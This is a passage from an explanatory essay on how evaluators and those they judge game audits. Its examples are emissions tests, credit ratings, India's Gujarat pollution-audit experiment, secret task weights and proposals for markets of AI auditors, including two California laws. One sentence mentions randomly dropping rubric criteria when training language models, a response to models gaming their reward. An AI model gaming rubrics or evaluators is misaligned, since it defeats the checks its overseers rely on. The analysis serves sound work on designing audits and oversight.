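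Garages don't choose their locations at random, so part of the difference in pass rates could reflect the cars and drivers nearby. The finding about lost customers is more direct evidence that garages cater to drivers, because it shows that failing a car is more likely to lose a garage the customer when the driver has other garages to choose from. The restriction on prices may also have encouraged leniency, since a garage that can't offer a cheaper test has fewer honest ways to attract customers.

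### Fitch and the corporate bond market

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. The growth of a third agency, Fitch, let researchers study what happened when competition increased. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn measured competition by Fitch's market share, which differed between industries and changed over time.

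As Fitch's share grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded and predicted defaults less well, which suggests that standards had fallen, not just that companies had become safer. Becker and Milbourn considered this troubling for those who wanted more competition between agencies.

Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015). They were concerned that industry features researchers can't observe might affect both Fitch's market share and ratings. For instance, if Fitch won more business in industries with unusually stable companies, ratings would be higher where Fitch was strong even if no agency had lowered its standards. Once they controlled for unobserved industry effects, they found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings, and concluded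 that competition had not inflated ratings.

Their design is more convincing than Becker and Milbourn's on whether competition raised ratings, because the earlier comparison works only if Fitch's growth was unrelated to other influences on ratings. It does not fully answer whether competition made ratings worse at predicting defaults, the other part of the earlier study. An agency under pressure to cut costs might do less careful work, making its ratings less accurate without raising them on average. Overall, the evidence that Fitch's growth led to catering seems weak.

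### Telling shopping from catering

The evidence of catering is stronger for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which repackage other debts into slices with different levels of risk. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), Griffin, Nickerson and Tang compared slices top-rated by both Moody's and S&P with slices top-rated by only one of them.

Slices with two top ratings defaulted more often than slices with one, which is hard to explain if agencies have fixed standards and issuers simply shop for the best ratings. In that case, a slice with only one top rating should be riskier, because the other agency may have wanted to rate it lower. Investors seem to have reasoned this way, since they paid more for slices with two ratings.

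Catering can explain this. Griffin and colleagues found that an agency was more likely to raise a rating above what its own model supported when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. If the stricter agency moves towards the more lenient one in this way, the second rating isn't an independent test of the slice. Later downgrades reflected these adjustments but the original prices did not, so investors apparently failed to notice them, like the trusting investors in Bolton and colleagues' model.

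Benmelech and Dlugosz found evidence of almost the opposite, since securities with a single rating did worse. The two studies covered different securities and outcomes, so both may be right. Some issuers may have dropped an agency that would not cooperate, while others may have persuaded both agencies to loosen their standards.

### An entrant with stricter standards

Competition had a different effect when S&P began rating American insurance companies, which only one agency, A.M. Best, had rated before. In *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market* (2012), Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips found that an insurer had to be stronger to get a given rating from S&P than to get a similar one from A.M. Best. The insurers that sought a second rating from S&P were stronger than average among those with the same A.M. Best rating.

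An invented example shows why a newcomer might choose to be strict. Suppose A.M. Best gives the same grade to a group of insurers whose quality is spread evenly between 60 and 80, so customers treat each of them as a 70. If S&P entered the market and gave its equivalent grade to everyone above 60, customers would learn nothing new and no insurer would pay for it. If S&P requires 72 instead, customers learn that insurers with both grades average 76, and those with only A.M. Best's grade now look like a 66. An insurer with a quality of 75 gains from paying S&P, though its weaker competitors would prefer that S&P had stayed out.

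Insurers paid for these ratings, just as bond issuers pay for theirs and drivers pay for certificates. But the strongest insurers wanted to stand out, and a rating could help them only if customers believed it, whereas a driver gains nothing from a certificate that is harder to get. Lerner and Tirole similarly argue that an owner may choose a strict certifier because users trust it, but here the strict certifier entered the market to meet the demand for ratings that customers would believe.

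The two agencies use different grading scales, so comparing their grades takes some judgement about which ones correspond. A newcomer might also start out strict to build a reputation and become more lenient later. Even so, S&P's entry clearly shows that a new evaluator doesn't have to set lower standards than the existing one.

### Smaller rating agencies

In *Competition and Credit Ratings after the Fall* (2018), Flynn and Ghent found that agencies that began rating structured securities after the 2008 financial crisis gave higher ratings than the established agencies. As the entrants' market share grew, the established agencies became more generous too. This happened even though the crisis had badly damaged the established agencies' reputations, which might have given a stricter entrant an opening.

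Egan-Jones, another small agency, earned its income from investors instead of issuers. Xia (2014), in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, compared S&P's ratings of companies before and after Egan-Jones began to cover them. Afterwards, S&P's ratings responded more to changes in credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information. Xia attributes this to S&P's concern for its reputation, since investors could now compare its ratings with those of Egan-Jones.

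Egan-Jones may have chosen to cover companies that were attracting more attention for other reasons, and that attention could also have improved S&P's work. But the result fits Gentzkow and Kamenica's model well, because a competitor paid by investors has more reason to expose a generous rating than one paid by the same issuers.

A rating agency may ease its standards after its reputation is damaged. In *Reputations and Credit Ratings* (2020), Baghai and Becker studied S&P after a procedural mistake in 2011 shut it out of much of the market for rating commercial mortgage-backed securities. S&P eased its standards relative to other agencies and won back some of the lost business. Bolton and colleagues assume that an agency loses business when it loses credibility with investors, but in this case issuers still decided whom to hire, and leniency seems to have helped S&P recover.

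### What separates the outcomes

To predict whether standards will rise or fall, it helps to know who pays for the verdict, who relies on it, whether errors become visible and what brings in future business. These are better guides than the number of evaluators, which predicts the direction poorly.

| | Emissions tests | CDO ratings | Insurer ratings | Ratings by Egan-Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
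| Who pays | Driver | Issuer | Insurer | Investors |
| Who relies on the verdict | The public, which has no choice of garage | Investors, many of them trusting | The insurer's customers | The investors who pay |
| Whether errors become visible | Rarely | Mostly in a downturn | When an insurer fails | When a company defaults |
| What brings in future business | Passing cars | Pleasing a few large arrangers | Being a credible sign of strength | Being useful to investors |
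| Effect of competition | More lenient tests | More generous ratings | A stricter entrant | Better ratings from S&P |

Who pays matters but does not determine the outcome, since insurers paid for S&P's stricter ratings. It matters most when the payer wants leniency and nobody else can take their own business away from a lenient evaluator. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who pays in such a market can raise standards without changing the number of evaluators.

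The other conditions interact. In the example with a fee of 4, the agency told the truth because a false rating cost it 9 on average, assuming investors recognised the lie whenever a bond defaulted. If they recognised it after only one default in three, the expected cost would fall to 3 and the agency would inflate. If competition also halved the fee to 2, the agency would go back to telling the truth, unless competition halved its future business as well.

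Exposing evaluators' errors does little to raise their standards if their future business doesn't depend on being right. Investors who learn that a rating agency is too generous may stop trusting it, which makes its good ratings less valuable to issuers. But drivers of high-emission cars who learn that an emissions-testing garage passes every car have more reason to go there.

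## Arrangements that reduce gaming

Factories in Gujarat had much the same freedom as those drivers. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly report from a certified private auditor, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable, even though no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and the regulator could decertify auditors that filed false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the required samples.

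### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed such an audit, most of them textile factories. For two years, 240 plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. The other 233, selected at random, came under new rules:

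- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

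Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants still audited under the old system and found that many of the auditors' reports were false. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, with 73% between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The rechecks found 41% within the limit and 19% in that range. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, presumably because writing down a figure just below the limit took less work than measuring.

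Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported 29 more readings in every 100 as compliant than the rechecks supported. Under the new system the excess was about 5 in 100, a reduction of roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement did not arise simply because better auditors volunteered for the new scheme.

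Plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

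More truthful reports did not bring many plants within the limit, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The share of compliant readings rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants may have cut the most because they were the most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases when pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when a plant was less than 50% over it. Plants responded to the standard that the regulator enforced, which was much laxer than the written one.

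#### What the design can separate

The experiment made all four changes together, and its sample was too small to test them separately. It therefore shows that the combination worked, but not which changes were necessary.

The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell during the first year, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. The bonus probably made reports more truthful, but every auditor in the scheme became eligible at once, so another change that season could explain the rise. Auditors who had recently been rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised they could be rechecked there too.

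Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because a firm that worked under both systems had the extra income in either case but reported differently under each. Duflo and colleagues argue that the flat fee, rechecks and random assignment depend on one another. An auditor with a flat fee and no rechecks can keep the money without doing the work, or take a bribe. If there are rechecks but no random assignment, auditors still have a reason to be known for leniency, since plants choose whom to rehire. If auditors are randomly assigned but paid the old price, their pay would not cover the cost of taking samples.

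More inspections alone seem to have reduced pollution less. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives preliminary results from a second experiment, in which plants received about four government inspections a year instead of two. Inspectors found more violations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The report suggests that an inspection was still several steps away from a sanction. The estimates are imprecise, so the difference between 0.1 and 0.21 could also be due to chance.

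Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the new audit system at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300. They call these figures tentative, and the cleanup cost includes buying equipment but not running it. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors they checked. Random assignment would cost more in fields where an auditor needs a long time to understand each client. For company accounts, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year.

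### Hiding which task will count

Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could run its filters properly just for the day. Unannounced visits address this, as unannounced tests would have for Volkswagen. An evaluator can also announce the date but keep secret what it will reward.

As early as 1830, Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they could not tell which parts an examination would cover. More recently, the magazine *U.S. News* published the exact weights behind its law school rankings, and schools responded by cutting full-time enrollment to raise their median test scores and by creating jobs for their own graduates.

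Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when such secrecy is worthwhile. An agent performs two tasks, and only the agent knows which it finds easier. As with the contractor in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, effort on one task replaces effort on the other. The employer wants both done, and can either announce a pay rate for each task or choose at random, after the work is finished, which task to reward more.

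Suppose a regulator wants a plant to reduce both air and water pollution. One pollutant takes the plant 1.25 times as much effort per unit to reduce, but the regulator doesn't know which. If x is the reduction in the easier pollutant and y the reduction in the harder one, effort costs the plant (x + 1.25y)²/2. The regulator wants balance, so it values each unit of the smaller reduction at 15 and each unit of the larger one at 5. For simplicity, the regulator measures both reductions exactly.

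If the regulator announces a payment of 5 per unit for either pollutant, the plant works only on the easier one, and x = 5. Now suppose the regulator announces that it will toss a coin after the work is done, pay 10 per unit for one pollutant and pay nothing for the other. Each unit still earns 5 on average, so a plant that cares only about its average payment behaves as before. But a plant that dislikes risk has a reason to work on both, because that guarantees it some payment however the coin lands. If it does work on both, the model gives the gap between the two reductions as

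x − y = log λ / (rβ),

where λ is the relative difficulty of the harder task (1.25), β is the rate for the rewarded task (10), and r measures the plant's aversion to risk. In the table, the cost of risk is what the plant would pay to avoid the uncertainty, and the net gain is the regulator's benefit minus that cost and the cost of effort.

| Scheme | Easier task | Harder task | Benefit | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Net gain |
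|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced, 5 for each | 5.0 | 0 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Coin toss, r = 0.005 | 4.4 | 0 | 22.2 | 9.9 | 1.2 | 11.1 |
| Coin toss, r = 0.01 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 30.8 | 9.9 | 0.6 | 20.3 |
| Coin toss, r = 0.05 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 37.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 27.8 |

The coin toss does worse than the announcement when the plant is only slightly averse to risk, because the plant still ignores the harder task and now also faces an uncertain payment. A more risk-averse plant balances its effort between the two tasks. It then faces less risk, because similar reductions earn similar payments whichever way the coin lands.

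If the regulator knew which pollutant was harder for the plant, it could instead announce a 25% higher rate for that one. The plant would then earn the same for its effort on either task and have no reason to neglect one. Without that knowledge, a higher rate for water, for example, would most attract plants that find water easy, and they would work on nothing else. Ederer and colleagues prove that when payments rise in proportion to measured results, no set of announced rates, even with a choice of contracts, can get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks.

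They also find three situations in which some announced contract beats any random one:

- The agent has no private knowledge about which task it finds easier.
- It dislikes risk too little to work on both tasks.
- The employer doesn't value balance enough.

Random weights do best when the two tasks are almost equally hard for the agent, or when the agent is very averse to risk and measurement is accurate. In those cases the employer can get nearly as much as if it knew the agent's preferences.

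The result of the coin toss must also stay secret, because a plant that knew it would work on one pollutant and ignore the other. The mechanism also needs a risk-averse agent. Yang and colleagues got modest gains by randomly dropping rubric criteria while training language models, but risk aversion probably doesn't explain the gains, because such training roughly maximises the average reward.

#### When announcing the test works better

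Hiding the questions can also discourage people from trying. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) concludes that people who find learning hard should know exactly what a test requires. Unlike Ederer and colleagues, he assumes that a test can cover only some of the topics.

Suppose a course has ten topics, the exam covers two, and knowing a topic that comes up is worth 10 to a student. If the topics are secret, each has a 20% chance of appearing, so learning it is worth 2 on average. A student who needs 1 unit of effort per topic learns all ten, while one who needs 4 units learns none. If the teacher announces the two topics, both students learn only those two.

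A teacher with both students therefore has to choose between one student learning ten topics while the other learns none, and each learning two. Secrecy produces more learning in total, but all of it goes to the student who needed less help. Testing five topics would make the exam longer but remove the conflict, because each topic would then be worth 5 on average and both students would learn all ten.

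Drivers face the same choice when they don't know where the police are. A few hidden patrols on a long road may deter hardly anyone from speeding, whereas an announced patrol slows traffic on at least one stretch. Hidden tests are suitable when the work takes agents little effort relative to the reward, or when evaluators can check a large part of it.

### Publishing every verdict

Keeping criteria secret does not stop an agent from collecting several verdicts and showing only the best. A rule that every verdict must be public would stop this. Bond investors, for example, would no longer have to guess how many ratings an issuer had hidden.

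The rule would have to cover informal opinions too, because otherwise issuers would ask agencies for a hint before applying. Publishing rejections can also leave buyers knowing less. In the model by Farhi and colleagues, this happens because it discourages sellers from trying the strictest certifier.

Disclosure does not prevent evaluators from adjusting their verdicts to please clients. In Gujarat, auditors falsified the ordinary audit reports even though the regulator received them, because plants could choose auditors who would do so. Publishing every verdict helps when evaluators are honest but agents choose which verdicts to show.

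A related measure changes when the evaluator is paid. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the credit-rating agencies that required upfront payment for ratings. An agency that has already been paid doesn't lose its fee by giving a poor rating. It can still lose the issuer's business on its next bond, so the change weakens the incentive to please clients without removing it.

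### Making evaluators pay for their errors

In the earlier example of a boom, based on the model by Bolton and colleagues, an inflated rating earned the agency a fee of 4 and cost it only 2.25 on average, because just 5% of bad bonds defaulted. Suppose the agency must also pay a penalty of 40 whenever a bond that it rated as good defaults. The expected cost of a lie rises to

0.9 × 0.05 × (50 + 40) = 4.05,

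which is just enough to keep the agency honest.

Agencies also pay the penalty for honest mistakes. An agency whose signal is correct 90% of the time will be wrong about one in ten of the bonds it sincerely rates as good. If 20% of bad bonds default, its expected penalty is 0.8 per good rating. If the signal is correct only 60% of the time, the expected penalty is 3.2, most of the fee. Liability therefore costs evaluators most where evaluation is hardest, and they may respond by raising their prices or refusing to give a verdict. An evaluator that is penalized for wrongly passing an agent but not for wrongly failing one also has a reason to fail doubtful cases, much as liability may lead doctors to order too many scans.

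None of this works unless somebody discovers the error. A rating agency's mistake may stay hidden for years, until a downturn. In Gujarat, half the rechecks took place within ten days of the audit, and an auditor who fell from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter earned 17,500 rupees less per audit. This mild form of liability was practical because a second person could measure the same chimney.

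### Having users pay

An evaluator paid by the people who rely on its verdicts has less reason to please those it judges. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared the credit ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This fits the evidence that coverage by Egan-Jones improved S&P's ratings.

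It is hard to get users to pay for a rating. Suppose a rating costs 40 to produce and is worth 1 to each of 100 investors. Together they would gain 60 by commissioning it, but an investor who expects to see the rating anyway has no reason to contribute. The agency can restrict the rating to subscribers, but then some people who would benefit don't see it, and subscribers may pass it on. Users can also be biased. An investor who already owns a bond may prefer a generous rating until they sell the bond.

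A compulsory levy prevents the free riding and keeps the evaluator from depending on particular clients. The researchers' funders paid for the audits in Gujarat, but a permanent scheme could charge the plants a levy. No plant could then withhold money from an auditor whose report it disliked.

### Markets for AI auditors

Some proposals for outside audits of AI developers rely on competition between auditors. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed *regulatory markets*, in which the government sets the outcomes that AI companies must achieve and licenses private regulators to make sure they do. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. Hadfield and Clark hope competition will produce better methods than a government could devise. The scheme carries the same danger as the emissions-testing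 market, so it depends on how well the government supervises the regulators it licenses.

Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han studied that problem in 2023 with an evolutionary model, in which companies and regulators gradually adopt the strategies with the highest payoffs. They compared two ways for the government to reward private regulators. A *bounty incentive* pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe conduct. A *vigilant incentive* pays unless the government finds that the regulator missed unsafe conduct it should have caught.

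An invented example shows why the difference matters. A thorough examination costs a regulator 2, and the reward is 10. Companies behave safely if their regulator is thorough and unsafely if it is careless. The government finds half of the cases that a careless regulator misses.

| Reward scheme | Thorough regulator earns | Careless regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −2 | 0 |
| Vigilant | 8 | 5 |

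Under the bounty, a thorough regulator deters the conduct it would be paid for catching, so it loses money and has a reason to become careless. The vigilant scheme pays the regulator for companies that behave well, but carelessness still pays better unless the government discovers more than 20% of the cases the regulator misses. As in Gujarat, someone must check the regulator's work. That may be harder for AI, since a second examiner can repeat a test of a model but cannot easily measure how likely the model is to cause a rare disaster.

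#### California's two laws

California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, sets up a verification scheme that is voluntary for AI developers. According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate some AI auditors as *independent verification organisations*. A developer that wants verification may pay one of them at "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result.

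| | Gujarat's ordinary audits | Gujarat's experiment | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Chance | The developer |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | The developer may |
| Are there routine rechecks? | No | Yes, of 20% of readings | The law requires none |
| What can a bad auditor lose? | Its certificate | Its certificate and, in the second year, part of its pay | Its designation |

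Banning payment by result removes the most direct incentive to give a favorable verdict, but a verifier can still hope that a satisfied developer will hire it again. Market rates are also a doubtful safeguard. In Gujarat the market rate was too low to pay for a proper audit, partly because auditors were skipping the work. The agency may be able to prevent this through its criteria for designating verifiers, which must cover conflicts of interest and technical expertise. Working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies will help develop those criteria, so these companies will have some influence over who qualifies to assess them.

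The scheme has one advantage over Gujarat's ordinary audits. A plant there needed a report just to stay open, whereas a developer that volunteers for verification presumably wants to convince somebody, possibly a court. Under the law, if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, evidence that an audit followed the recognised standards is relevant but does not settle the case. A developer that expects a sceptical court may therefore prefer a strict verifier, as the owner of a weak technology does in Lerner and Tirole's model.

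This works only if courts and customers can tell strict verifiers from lenient ones. Each organisation must send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of its standards and methods, which should help, although the organisation may remove trade secrets and security details. The law does not require the summary to list the organisation's verdicts, so a developer could consult several verifiers and mention only the most favourable verdict.

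The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write its criteria and procedures, and an organisation's first yearly report is due at least 12 months after its designation. Evidence on how the verifiers behave will therefore not be available for some time.

A second California bill, AB 1405, on registering AI auditors, also became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis by the California Senate Committee on Appropriations, describes the July 2025 version of the bill, which let auditors register with the same state agency and let the public report misconduct by an auditor. The agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on it.

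Public complaints cost less than repeating a fifth of all audits, but they depend on someone noticing that an audit was wrong. An employee of the developer or the auditor might notice, but a member of the public who sees only the final verdict usually could not, just as people living near the Gujarat plants could not have known that the reported readings were false.
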